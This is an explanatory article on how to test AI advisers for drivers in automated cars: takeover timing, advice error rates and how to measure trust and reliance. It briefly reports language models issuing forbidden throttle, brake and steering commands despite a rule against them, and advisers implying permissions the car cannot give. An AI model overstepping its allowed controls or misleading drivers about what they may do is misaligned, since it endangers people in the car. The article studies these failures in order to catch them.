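# Evaluating AI that advises drivers in automated cars: trust, takeover quality and safety cases

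## What an advisory driving AI does and what must be shown about it

An advisory driving AI monitors the road and the person in the driver's seat, then warns, explains, asks a question or stays silent. The driver or a separate automated system steers, brakes and accelerates, so the AI affects the journey only through what a person does after hearing it. The component that gives the advice is called the advisory layer, and the rule that determines whether, when and how it speaks is called its interaction policy.

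Cars have warned drivers about seat belts, lane departures and drowsiness for decades. Language models can also ask a follow-up question, interpret the answer and remember it on the next trip. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) treats this as one form of "agentic driving", meaning goal-directed reasoning coupled with driving-related action and feedback. She notes that the reasoning can take place entirely in the conversation while a separate component keeps the authority to move the car.

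That separation limits the harm a bad adviser can do, because it cannot steer the car into a barrier itself. It can still persuade a driver to swerve, or leave them watching a film for four seconds too long. Most of what a developer has to show is therefore how drivers respond to the adviser, and tests of the software alone cannot show that.

### Who is driving, and for how long

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Levels 2 and 3 matter most for advisers. Under assisted driving (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it throughout and act on hazards even if the car shows no sign of trouble. Under conditional automation (Level 3), the car drives itself under set conditions, such as on certain motorways in good weather, and the driver may look away but must take over when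 asked. Legal responsibility stays with the driver at Level 2, but the driver, the carmaker and the system supplier can share it at Level 3, as Liu Fawang of China's industry ministry explained in China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026).

The same advice can be fine at Level 3 and dangerous at Level 2. "You can continue reading" is reasonable advice in a Level 3 car while its operating conditions hold, but in a Level 2 car it encourages drivers to stop supervising the car, which they must do whenever the system is on.

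When a Level 3 car is about to leave the conditions it can drive in, it issues a takeover request, which tells the driver to resume driving. The time budget is the time from that request until the driver must be in control. The UN rules for Level 3 lane keeping set a transition period of ten seconds, in which a car travels about 220 metres at 80 km/h and 360 metres at 130 km/h. In that time the driver has to notice and understand the signal, take in the road and the state of the car, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out. A hand on the wheel after two seconds shows only that this process has begun. Takeover quality is how safely and steadily the person drives during and after the takeover, as distinct from how quickly they respond.

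If nobody responds, the car has to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, typically slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. This is safer than continuing into a situation the system cannot handle, but a car stopped in a motorway lane just before roadworks is also a hazard, so a good adviser should make the manoeuvre rarer.

### "I'm ready"

Suppose a Level 3 car approaches unfamiliar roadworks while its driver watches a film. The car asks the driver to pause the film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says "I'm ready."

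The exchange in Feng's example doesn't show whether the driver understands the situation, even though it sounds like a success. The driver may have seen that the left lane is closed and know that the car must merge right, or may have looked up only because a voice told them to and seen some cones without understanding what they meant. "I'm ready" could mean that the driver can take the wheel now, but it could equally mean that they are sure the car will manage, or that they want to get back to their film. The glance is also weaker evidence of attention than a spontaneous one would be, because the car's question prompted it.

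Researchers use separate terms for four things that this answer combines. Trust is the driver's attitude that the system will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is what the driver does with the system, such as following its advice or leaving it in control. A driver who goes straight back to the film is relying on the car, regardless of how they would answer a trust questionnaire. Comprehension is the driver's understanding of the scene and their own part in it, such as which lane is open, what the car is about to do and what the driver is supposed to do. Readiness is the driver's current ability to understand the scene and control the car.

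Willingness to delegate and readiness to resume control do not always go together. Feng observes that a person can happily delegate while unfit to take over, or distrust the automation while perfectly able to step in. Stored preferences are also of little help in judging readiness, since a record that a driver likes brisk progress does not show whether they are awake.

Trust also should be defined in relation to a specific capability. It is calibrated when it matches how well that capability works, but a car has several capabilities, and they may all use the same voice. Excellent directions from an adviser might lead a driver to put more trust in the steering system, which may deserve less trust than the adviser. Feng proposes this mechanism for investigation and does not claim that it has been established. It seems plausible enough to make a single question about "trust in the car" a poor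 measure when the car has an adviser.

After the driver answers, the car can continue preparing them, request the takeover, or keep control for now. A follow-up question such as "which lane is open?" would help show whether the driver has understood or is just being polite, but it would also use up seconds and attention as the car approaches the roadworks. Every interaction policy has to set how much checking is worth that delay and distraction.

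### Advisor, Co-Pilot and Guardian

Levels of automation describe who drives, but they give little guidance on how an AI should behave towards the person it is helping. Huang, Lo and colleagues (2025) propose three roles to fill this gap in *Toward AI Standardization*. An Advisor gives the driver information, such as "Sharp curve in 600 feet", and never touches the controls. A Co-Pilot shares control, for instance by applying a little torque to the steering wheel, and the driver can override it at any time. A Guardian stays in the background until a collision is imminent, then takes over completely, if necessary against the driver's input.

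A strictly advisory layer is an Advisor in this sense, except that it stays an Advisor whatever the driver does. Huang and colleagues let the AI change roles as the situation demands, so if a driver ignores repeated alerts, the Advisor may become a Co-Pilot. That may well be good design, but a system that can take over steering needs all the evidence that any steering system needs, even if it only advises for the first part of the trip. With a strictly advisory layer, any escalation belongs to another component with its own tests.

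There is little evidence for the framework itself so far. In an online survey about e-scooters with 473 valid responses, Huang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three roles in rated usefulness or satisfaction. Respondents preferred sound to visual or tactile signals, and a plainly informative voice ("Exit ahead") to a conversational one. These are opinions about illustrated scooter interfaces, and a driver with ten seconds to find the open lane is in a very different situation. The framework still needs simulator and field tests. Still, the result on voices is a small reason not to assume that people prefer a chattier adviser.

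### MILD, a recent design

*MILD* (Mediator-in-the-Loop Driving), by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes in more detail what an advisory layer might contain, using a system designed for Level 2 cars. One AI model, the perception agent, takes ten seconds of video from inside and outside the car, refreshed every two seconds, and turns it into labels (gaze, grip on the wheel, traffic) and a short summary of how the scene developed. A retrieval step adds the relevant traffic rules, the vehicle's limits and the driver's preferences. A small language model, the strategy agent, then writes a structured plan of a few actions, each with a rationale and supporting evidence. The actions can be messages to the driver, driving suggestions such as a longer following gap, or changes to heating and lighting.

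An automatic checker scores each plan between 0 and 1:

score = 0.5 × compliance + 0.3 × evidence + 0.2 × structure

The evidence term measures how much of what the plan cites appears in the perceived scene or the retrieved rules, and the structure term measures whether the plan is complete and well formed. Compliance is 1 − L/4 − 0.1 × C, with a floor of zero. L is the severity of the worst violation, from 4 for a breach of traffic law down to 1 for advice that does not fit the scene, and C is the number of violations, up to ten. A plan that breaks the law loses the whole compliance term but can still score as much as 0.5. This does little harm in training, where the score is only used to rank two candidate plans and push the model towards the better one. The score would be far too lenient for deciding which advice reaches the driver of a moving car, unless a separate rule rejected illegal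 advice.

MILD forbids throttle, brake and steering commands, and any such command invalidates the plan, but its language models produced them anyway. On AIDE, a dataset of real driving with cameras facing both ways, they appeared in about 12% of the valid plans from an untuned Llama model and about 8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training with the checker's scores reduced the rate to 1.03% for Llama and 0.35% for Qwen. Even at 0.35%, a model producing one plan every two seconds would issue about six forbidden commands an hour, if everyday driving resembled the test set. The software and wiring around the model therefore have to block these commands, whatever the model writes. It is less clear whether suggesting a following gap counts as control, but if the assistance system adopts the gap without asking the driver, the adviser is already influencing how the car moves.

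Wang and colleagues also asked twenty drivers in China to rate plans on five-point scales without knowing which version of the system had written them. In scenes where the problem was the driver's state, such as distraction or distress, rated adequacy fell from 4.52 to 2.85 when the researchers removed cabin information from the strategy agent's input. In scenes where the danger was outside the car, removing road information lowered it from 4.60 to 2.20. These results are decent support for monitoring both the cabin and the road, but they are not evidence about reliance or takeovers, because the drivers were judging plans for recorded scenes.

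Response time also limits what MILD can advise on. In the standard configuration, 95% of responses arrived within 1.54 seconds. An event just after one refresh can wait two seconds for the next, so in a slow case the advice arrives about three and a half seconds after the event. A car at 130 km/h travels nearly 130 metres in that time. Wang and colleagues therefore leave collision avoidance to the underlying driving system and reserve MILD for advice that can be delayed, which would include "Roadworks in two kilometres" but not "Cones, move right now".

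### Where an adviser could ride today

An advisory driving AI would mostly be used in Level 2 cars. European carmakers were retreating from Level 3 in early 2026, largely for commercial reasons. The systems cost €6,000 to €7,000, according to S&P Global, and until recently worked only up to 60 km/h, in good weather, on approved German motorways. The manufacturer is also liable while the system drives. BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable, and the company is dropping its system from the facelifted 7 Series. Stellantis had already shelved its programme in 2025.

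Mercedes-Benz has given slightly different accounts of its plans. *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* (Jacobs) reports that a spokesperson, Tobias Mueller, defended the Level 3 pause by pointing to a more useful system two or three years away. Later, according to Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, spoke of skipping Level 3 altogether and reaching Level 4, where no human has to supervise or stand by, some time after 2030. Either way, the company is focusing on Level 2 in the near term. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) gives the end of 2026 as the German launch date for hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 km/h, during which the driver must always be ready to take over.

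China has moved cautiously the other way. On 15 December 2025 it approved its first two Level 3 models, one for designated roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h and one for congested traffic in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h. As of February 2026 consumers could not buy either model, a manager at the carmaker Changan explained in People's Daily's *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩*; only pilot operators may run them. Mandatory safety standards were introduced in August, and by late October the ministry was working on a second batch, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). BYD has since obtained a permit to test Level 3 at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026), though the permit does not cover sales.

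According to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*, drivers in the Chinese pilots are allowed to look away from the road only briefly, so they probably could not watch a film. The roadworks scene therefore goes slightly beyond what is available now, and an adviser released today would mostly help people who are already supposed to be watching the road.

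### Four claims

A developer who wants to put an adviser in front of drivers has four claims to support.

1. The advice is correct and timely. "Merge right" has to be true of the road ahead, and it has to arrive while there is still road left to merge in.
2. Drivers rely on it appropriately. They follow it where it is good and discount it where it is wrong or out of its depth. Favourable ratings do not establish this. Feng points to research on passengers negotiating with an automated car, in which people rated the system well and also tried to get round its refusal to speed.
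3. Takeovers become safer, or at least no worse. The natural comparison is the same car with an ordinary takeover request and no adviser. Much depends on when the adviser speaks: a word before the request gives the driver extra preparation, whereas a conversation that holds the request back eats into the time budget. Averages can hide the worst case here, the driver whom the system confidently but wrongly judges to be ready.
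4. The benefit lasts with repeated use. Drivers may stop listening after the twentieth warning, or stop looking for themselves because a warning has always come. Remembered preferences go stale, and a software update can change what the car is able to do while the driver's expectations stay where they were.

Evidence for one of these claims does not support the next. An adviser could be right every time and still make takeovers worse, if drivers wait for it to finish its sentence before they look up. Only the correctness and speed of the advice are well suited to testing without a driver, and such tests are also the cheapest way to identify a bad adviser.

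## Software tests of the advice, before anyone drives with it

Developers can test advice without a driver by running the adviser on recorded drives and comparing its advice with what was on the road. Testers cut the video into short segments, label the hazards in each one and count the mismatches. The recording does not change in response to the advice, so this method cannot show whether a warning would have helped. In a simulator, the car can respond to the advice, but only as the programmers assume a driver would.

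### Five error rates

Different errors need different fixes, so an overall accuracy figure is not much use. For the drive towards the roadworks, a developer would want at least these five rates.

| Error | Example at the roadworks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Merge left" when the left lane is closed | Wrong messages ÷ all messages |
| Late | "Merge right" when the car has already reached the cones | Correct warnings that end too late to act on ÷ all correct warnings |
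| Missing | Silence before the closed lane | Hazards without a warning ÷ all hazards |
| Needless | A warning about cones on the opposite carriageway | Hazard-free segments with a warning ÷ all hazard-free segments |
| False permission | "You can continue reading" just before a takeover request | Messages implying a permission the car cannot give ÷ all messages |

The rates only make sense together. An adviser that never speaks gives no wrong advice, and one that never stops talking misses very little.

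*Vision-Language Truck Driving Advisories Grounded in Provincial Rules and Forecast Risks* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports several such rates for a small model that advises truck drivers. On 1,936 ten-second segments of Canadian dashcam video, the model missed the risk in 15.4% of the segments that had one and warned in 27.7% of those that had none. It gave 153 needless warnings in about five and a half hours of video, or 28 an hour, before the system drops immediate repeats. The researchers checked 30 of these by eye and found that 29 were about a vehicle far ahead or in the next lane, so most of the needless warnings probably described something real that did not matter.

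Both rates depend on labels supplied by another AI model. On a separate truck dataset, that model answered an average of 81% of questions about the scene correctly. The adviser's "misses" are therefore hazards that the labelling model detected and the adviser did not. If neither detected a hazard, the test counts that as a success.

Human annotators also checked 300 of the messages against provincial traffic rules and judged that 97.7% conformed. The seven that failed all told the driver to keep the same speed instead of slowing down, and four of these were in work zones that the model had labelled as such. The system was also poor at predicting lane closures before they came into view, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An adviser that has to prepare a driver for roadworks two kilometres away probably needs a map or a traffic feed as well as a camera.

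An AI can give wrong advice because it misperceives the scene. *RiskCueBench* (2026) documents a case in which a car drove the wrong way into the driver's lane and Gemini described an empty underground car park. Errors can also arise after perception, when the system puts what it has detected into words. *Commit2Drive* (2026) examines a driving model whose language component answers questions about hazards that its perception component has already reported. The two components disagreed on 12.9% of the frames scored for hazards, and the language component was wrong in 84% of the scored disagreements. This is a good reason to check each spoken claim against the perception data before the driver hears it.

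To score timing, testers have to define what counts as too early as well as too late. *Observe Before You Alert* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) tests VLAlert, a model that outputs one of three decisions every second, which are to stay silent, observe for longer or alert the driver. The overall score is the geometric mean of how well the system ranks dangerous moments, the share of dangerous videos in which it alerts, the share of alerts that come at the right time, and the lead time relative to a target, so a zero on any of these makes the whole score zero. VLAlert scored 0.488, and the best rival system scored 0.475.

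The component scores are more informative than the total. VLAlert alerted in 88% of the dangerous videos, but only 19% of its alerts, counted second by second, fell in the period labelled for alerting, normally the last five seconds before the event. Some of the other alerts may have been sensible early warnings. A test for a Level 3 adviser would need a longer window, or it would penalise the adviser for giving drivers the ten seconds' warning they are supposed to have.

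False permission needs a separate test because a true message can still mislead drivers about what they may do. Feng points out that even paraphrasing a message can change the permission it implies. A tester could ask people what they would feel free to do after hearing each message, then compare their answers with what the car's current mode allows. The same message should be tested at Level 2, at Level 3 and shortly before a takeover request.

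The test should also include drivers who ask outright for permission to do something unsafe. In *DriveSafe* (2026), six older language models refused between 0% and 86% of unsafe driving requests, depending on the model and the type of risk. Answering "No, please look at the road now" is more useful to a driver than politely refusing to discuss the request, so a high refusal rate is not quite the goal.

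### DriveMCP, a test in simulation

*DriveMCP* (Nadiri, Cina and Rad, 2026) tested a complete assistant in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A conventional detector tracks nearby vehicles and pedestrians from camera and lidar data. DriveLM, a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), answers preset questions about signs, speed limits and which country's rules apply. A parser turns these answers into data fields such as "speed limit: 80 km/h", each with a confidence level and a record of its source.

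When the car meets a new sign, a border or a slippery road, DriveMCP calls up to three outside tools. One looks up the local traffic code, another estimates the grip of the road, and the third reads the car's own fault codes. The system is named after the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between language models and tools, which it uses to connect to them. DriveMCP combines the results into one recommendation, putting traffic law first and then lowering the recommended speed for poor grip or faulty brakes. If the legal limit and the safe speed differ, it tells the driver both.

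DriveMCP can also intervene in the driving, so it is more than an advisory layer. A component called the arbiter chooses between speaking and acting, starting from a risk score:

risk = 0.6 × max(0, (2.5 − TTC) / 2.5) + 0.3 × G + 0.1 × H

TTC is the time to collision in seconds, meaning the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. G is 1 if the gap is shorter than a minimum safe distance and 0 otherwise. H measures the car's own faults from 0 to 1. The minimum distance is what the car covers in a 0.7-second reaction time, plus its braking distance, plus two metres. The arbiter then compares two values:

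value of acting = risk − 0.6

value of speaking = 0.6 × risk − 0.05

It acts only if the gap is too short and acting beats speaking by more than 0.2. Otherwise it speaks.

These constants cannot have produced the reported results. The value of acting minus the value of speaking is 0.4 × risk − 0.55, which is at most −0.15 because the risk score cannot exceed 1. DriveMCP should therefore never act, yet Nadiri and colleagues report 1.8 interventions per 10 km at this setting. Either the paper contains a misprint or the tested software used a different rule. The advice may be unaffected, but nobody could reproduce the interventions from the published formula.

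The rule also always produces a message, though a separate component suppresses repeats. The metrics count needless interventions but not needless advice.

Nadiri and colleagues compared the full system with three simpler versions in rain with foreign-language signs, on routes that cross a border, and on roads with variable speed limits. Each figure is an average over ten runs. The results for the border crossings were typical:

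| Version | Infractions per 10 km | Hazard response | Time to produce advice | Time to collision at first escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM alone | 0.9 | 1.02 s | 0.61 s | 1.6 s |
| DriveLM with retrieved traffic rules | 0.5 | 0.95 s | 0.71 s | 1.7 s |
| Tools without the arbiter | 0.3 | 0.70 s | 0.27 s | 2.3 s |
| Full DriveMCP | 0.2 | 0.72 s | 0.31 s | 2.1 s |

Most of the improvement came from the tools. The arbiter removed a further 0.1 infractions per 10 km, which is no more than the variation between runs. With it, the system escalated slightly later. Looking up the rules mattered most. When the researchers switched off retrieval in the rules tool, infractions rose from 0.2 to 0.9, the same as for DriveLM alone.

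The fault-injection tests are more useful to developers because they show which errors worsen performance most. When the researchers deleted 10% of the speed-limit signs from the system's input, infractions doubled to 0.4 per 10 km. Misreading 10% of the limits raised infractions to 0.6, so wrong limits were worse than missing ones. With 30% of the signs missing, infractions reached 0.8 and the system lost most of its advantage. Removing tracked vehicles and pedestrians mainly slowed its response to hazards, from 0.72 to 1.05 seconds when 30% were missing.

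In another test, the researchers weakened the brakes without changing anything the camera could see. DriveMCP read the fault codes and recommended 65 km/h, while DriveLM alone recommended 78. Near-collisions fell from 0.9 to 0.2 per 10 km.

The number of infractions counted for an adviser depends on what the simulation assumes drivers do with the advice. "Hazard response" in the table ends when the system gives an effective warning or intervenes, so it does not measure how long a person would take to react. Nadiri and colleagues leave distraction, overreliance and the calibration of trust to future work.

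### Comparing an adviser with 45 drivers

Another approach compares an adviser's scene descriptions and recommendations with those of experienced drivers. Kim and Park (2025), in *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance*, showed 45 people with at least five years' driving experience three scenes: a sudden lane change around an accident, a rollover caused by a loose wheel, and a crash on a snowy road. The drivers described each scene in writing and proposed at least two responses. GPT-4, connected to an image-recognition system, did the same task.

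Two experts used a five-point scale to rate how similar the human and AI answers were. The descriptions averaged 4.20 and the recommended responses 3.38, so the system was better at matching what drivers saw than what they would do. Two standard automatic measures of text similarity barely showed this difference. One gave 0.76 for descriptions and 0.75 for responses, and the other gave 0.73 and 0.75.

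Experts can also rate two descriptions as similar when one omits something important. One driver noted that a solid line prohibited the lane change that cars were making around the accident. GPT-4's description did not mention the line, but both experts gave the two descriptions full marks for similarity.

Inoshita (2026), in *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion*, proposes scoring messages on whether their tone fits the risk, their relevance to the situation, their brevity, the mental load they impose and how acceptable the driver is likely to find them. Three language models acting as judges agreed well on the scores, which makes the method repeatable, but all three could be wrong in the same way about what a stressed driver will accept.

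Kim and Park also gave the drivers a trust questionnaire before the task and again after they had read the AI's answers. The average score rose from 50.70 to 59.97, but this does not show that trust became better calibrated. Every driver saw the same apparently sensible answers, so the study could not test whether trust would have fallen after bad ones.

Written answers are weak evidence of how advice would work while driving. The participants could read at their own pace and did not have to stop watching a film or control a car. They could therefore judge GPT-4's advice for the lane-change scene sensible even though it was too long for a driver to use. The advice is about 80 words long and would take roughly half a minute to say aloud, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 900 metres.

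GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model would probably write better answers. The nearest newer comparison uses drivers' actions rather than their written answers. Wang, Li and Zhou ran VLAlert on 221 clips in which a person had taken over from a driver-assistance system on a real road. VLAlert gave an alert within the five seconds before the takeover in 88.7% of the clips, compared with 74.2% for the best rival, which suggests that it responds to many of the same dangers as drivers do. But these drivers took over without an alert, so the test cannot show whether one would have helped them, or helped drivers who noticed nothing.

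### Where ten seconds go

Response time deserves its own calculation, because a dialogue uses up road. The figures below are invented, for a car travelling at 100 km/h.

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Whole time budget | 10 s | 278 m |
| The system responds | 1.2 s | 33 m |
| The adviser speaks | 3 s | 83 m |
| The driver answers | 2 s | 56 m |
| Left to complete the takeover | 3.8 s | 106 m |

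The driver can look up while the adviser is talking, so not all of the 6.2 seconds are lost. But a second exchange of the same length would bring the total to 12.4 seconds, more than the time budget. Any conversation about which lane is open therefore has to start well before the takeover request.

Measured response times change the result considerably. If the system took 0.3 seconds, as DriveMCP did in simulation, 4.7 seconds would remain. The truck adviser needed about 3.9 seconds per segment on a desktop graphics card, which would leave about one second, or 29 metres. A developer should do this calculation with the slowest responses as well as the average, because some drivers will get the slow ones.

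Three seconds is also only enough time for seven or eight words at 150 words a minute, such as "Left lane closed ahead, please merge right." The truck adviser's messages averaged 11 words, which would take about 4.4 seconds at that rate.

### Why one test run is not enough

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same scene can produce good advice in one run and bad advice in the next. If an adviser gives unsafe advice in 2% of runs at the roadworks, a single run has a 98% chance of missing the problem, while a hundred independent runs have an 87% chance of catching it at least once.

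Scores can fall a lot when questions are repeated. In *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about driving scenes several times, shuffling the options, and counted a question as correct only if the model was right every time. GPT-4o's score fell from 76.2% to 66.1%, and one of the weaker models' scores fell from 41.8% to 18.7%. The paper defines "flip rate" as the probability that a model's preferred answer changes when the options are reordered.

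Newer models also vary between attempts. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four recent models had up to three attempts each at steering a real Toyota Corolla around a course marked with cones. GPT-6 Astra completed the course on its second attempt, and no other attempt by any model got past halfway. With only one attempt, Astra would have failed. However, the attempts were not independent, because each model could remember its earlier ones.

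A spoken adviser can be tested with paraphrases, since it has no answer options to shuffle. "Can I keep watching?" and "Is it OK if I finish this episode?" should get answers that mean the same thing, as should two descriptions of the same closed lane. *ICR-Drive* (2026) argues for testing reworded instructions in a simulator where the car responds, because a small misunderstanding can grow during a drive. For an adviser, that would mean following the whole exchange up to the takeover as well as grading the first reply.

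Developers need to repeat these tests after any change to the model, even one that seems to affect only style. Jiang and colleagues gave their truck adviser a second round of training to make its messages sound more natural. The miss rate hardly moved, from 15.4% to 15.2%, but the wording changed in 1,530 of the 1,936 test segments. Average error rates would not show how many messages had changed, and any of the new ones might imply a permission that the old version did not.

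The same applies to changes outside the model. Ramabadran and colleagues found that the framing of the task and the format of the tool output affected whether models would drive or refuse. An edit to an adviser's instructions therefore counts as an update, and so does a new edition of the traffic rules. DriveMCP labels each set of rules with a version number and a digital fingerprint, so a tester can trace a change in advice to the rules behind it.

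A sensible retest runs the old and new versions the same number of times on the same scenes, and compares individual messages as well as rates. It should also include some scenes the developers have never used, in case they have tuned the adviser to the familiar ones. If another company hosts the language model, the developers need to be able to delay an update until the retest is finished.

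## Questionnaires and behaviour as evidence of trust

Software tests give a developer the adviser's error rates. The developer then needs to find out whether drivers rely on the adviser in a way that fits those rates. If one message in five is wrong, a driver who trusts the adviser completely will follow a lot of bad advice. Developers may still aim for high trust, because people who trust an adviser are more likely to leave it switched on.

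John Lee and Katrina See argued in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, and much of the research on automated cars uses their definition of trust. Kim (2024) explains in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles* that drivers who trust a system too much may misuse it, while those who trust it too little may abandon one that would have helped. Trust is only one cause of reliance, so a tired driver may use a system they distrust, and someone who enjoys driving may switch off one they trust.

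A driver's trust can match an adviser's average accuracy and still be too high or too low in particular conditions. Suppose an adviser is right about 95% of lane closures by day and 60% in heavy rain at night. A driver who expects it to be right 80% of the time in all conditions trusts it too little by day and too much on rainy nights. Lee and See use "resolution" for how closely trust follows such differences in capability, and "specificity" for whether trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular occasion.

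### Asking drivers

The main questionnaires differ in whether they ask about a system in general or about what has just happened.

| Instrument | Example | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Jian checklist (2000) | "The system is deceptive" | 12 items from 1 to 7. Reverse the five about distrust, then average |
| Trust in Automation scale (2019) | "The system works reliably" | 19 items from 1 to 5. Average within each of six subscales |
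| Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving (2020) | "I trust the automation in this situation" | Six items from 1 to 7. Reverse three, then average |
| Repeated single rating | "What is your current level of trust in the automation?" | One number, for example from 0 to 100, several times in a drive |

Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury built their checklist from words that people associate with trust and distrust. It is therefore a reasonable record of how people talk about trust, but the way it was built is no evidence that a high score predicts what someone will do in a car. Few drivers would call lane keeping "deceptive", although the word suits an adviser that sounds more certain than it should.

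Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation scale has better evidence for use in driving. He cut 57 candidate items to 19 after one online study and checked how they grouped in a second. An unreliable driving system received lower ratings than a reliable one, and in a later simulator study the ratings predicted reliance and how drivers monitored the road. The subscales cover reliability, understanding, familiarity, the developers' intentions, a person's general tendency to trust machines, and trust itself. Reporting them separately makes sense because a driver who cannot predict what the adviser will do needs a different fix from one who distrusts all machines.

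General scales are poorly suited to single events such as an approach to roadworks. Brittany Holthausen and colleagues designed the situational scale for such events and tested it online with 303 people in the United States and Germany, who watched videos of an automated car. Its items cover trust, whether the car reacted appropriately, whether it made an unsafe judgement, whether the driver would have done better, and whether the driver could have done something else meanwhile. The remaining item is "The situation was risky". Because roadworks are risky whoever is driving, this item can lower the total score even if the driver's opinion of the car has not changed.

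A single trust rating is quick enough to repeat during a drive. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, asked simulator drivers for one when the car stopped at certain junctions. Researchers can't spot a careless answer from one question, and asking it can make drivers think about trust when they otherwise would not. But a questionnaire at the end of the drive can miss changes in trust along the way. In two simulator studies, Kraus et al. (2019, *The more you know*) found that trust rose over the first interactions, fell after a malfunction, and then recovered. Takeovers caused a similar dip in the study that tested them. In the second study, drivers who had more information about the system showed no dip after the malfunction.

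These scores cannot show whether trust is deserved, because the scales are not tied to the adviser's error rate. A trust score of 5.6 out of 7 cannot be compared with an accuracy of 80%. Developers can partly address this by asking drivers how many of the next 20 messages they expect to be right. If a driver answers 19 and the true figure is 16, the driver has overestimated by three. This measures only the driver's belief about accuracy, which is narrower than trust, but it is the part that a developer can check.

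In a car with an adviser, every questionnaire item should also name the component it covers, so that drivers don't rate the voice when the tester means the steering. The reworded scale then needs its own validation.

### Watching what drivers do

Behaviour is closer than a rating to what a developer cares about, but it always has causes other than trust.

| Observation | Possible sign of | Other explanations |
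|---|---|---|
| Few glances at the road | Trust in the car's ability to spot hazards | An absorbing film, drowsiness, an empty road |
| Leaving the automation on (delegation) | Trust in its driving | Tiredness, or uncertainty about how to switch it off |
| Refusing or reversing a manoeuvre (overruling) | Distrust | Impatience, or a correct judgement that the manoeuvre was unsafe |
| Following advice | Trust in the adviser | The driver had already seen the cones |
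| A faster heartbeat or sweatier palms | Fear that the car cannot cope | A loud alert, a hot cabin, a frightening film |

Some evidence supports using drivers' glances at the road as a measure of trust. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, cite an earlier experiment in which people who trusted the automation more checked the road less often while busy with another task. If the car has an AI adviser, testers should count the glances it prompts separately from spontaneous ones.

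Overruling can be misleading in the other direction. In a simulator study of 28 people, Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022) found that participants rejected the car's overtaking manoeuvres less often, and reported more trust and less conflict with the car, when they could verify the information it gave them. This is a good argument for showing drivers the evidence behind a manoeuvre. But fewer rejections are an improvement only if the manoeuvres were safe, and a useful adviser would make drivers more likely to reject a dangerous one.

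To measure whether drivers follow advice, a tester needs to know what they would have done without it. If 70% of drivers merge right at the roadworks without advice and 85% do so after hearing "merge right", the advice raised the rate by about 15 percentage points. The 85% compliance rate alone would greatly overstate the adviser's influence.

Physiological measures run continuously and don't require the driver to answer a question or make a decision. However, skin conductance and heart rate mostly track arousal, and they don't show what caused it. The same jump could come from the film, fear of the car or fear of the lorry beside it. Pupil size also changes with the light. Jeevanandam and Jain list ten earlier systems that estimate a person's mental state while the person works with automation. Seven estimate trust, using inputs such as interventions, response times, ratings and eye tracking,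 but none of the seven uses heart rate or skin conductance. The one system that uses pupil size estimates workload. Physiological signals are probably most useful for finding the moment when a driver reacted to something, so that the tester can ask about it afterwards.

### Two drivers who trust the adviser equally

Ratings can hide differences in how drivers respond to right and wrong advice. In an invented example, an adviser gives two drivers the same 100 messages, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Driver A follows 76 of the right messages and 12 of the wrong ones. Driver B follows 72 of the right messages and 4 of the wrong ones.

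| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reliance: right messages followed plus wrong messages ignored, ÷ all messages | (76 + 8) ÷ 100 = 84% | (72 + 16) ÷ 100 = 88% |
| Over-reliance: wrong messages followed ÷ all wrong messages | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% |
| Under-reliance: right messages ignored ÷ all right messages | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.64 − 0.25 ≈ 1.4 | 1.28 − (−0.84) ≈ 2.1 |

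Both drivers could honestly say that the adviser is usually right and that they trust it, and both could score 5.5 out of 7. Their rates of appropriate reliance also look similar, but A follows three times as many wrong messages as B. A driver who obeyed every message without thinking would reach 80% appropriate reliance, only four percentage points below A's 84%.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures how well a driver tells right messages from wrong ones. The calculation takes the share of right messages that the driver follows and the share of wrong ones, converts each into a position on a standard bell curve, and subtracts the second from the first:

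d′ = z(right messages followed) − z(wrong messages followed)

A driver who follows both kinds of advice equally often has a d′ of zero, whether they follow nearly all of it or hardly any. The formula has no finite value if either share is 0% or 100%, so researchers usually adjust the counts slightly.

A driver can have a low d′ without being gullible. Someone who is looking only at a film cannot check the advice "merge right", so their d′ would be near zero whatever their attitude. The remedy might be to show the closed lane on the screen rather than to warn the driver to trust the adviser less.

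The two kinds of mistake also do different amounts of harm. If following a wrong message does five times as much harm as ignoring a right one, A's mistakes do 12 × 5 + 4 = 64 units of harm and B's do 4 × 5 + 8 = 28. If both kinds were equally harmful, the totals would be 16 and 12.

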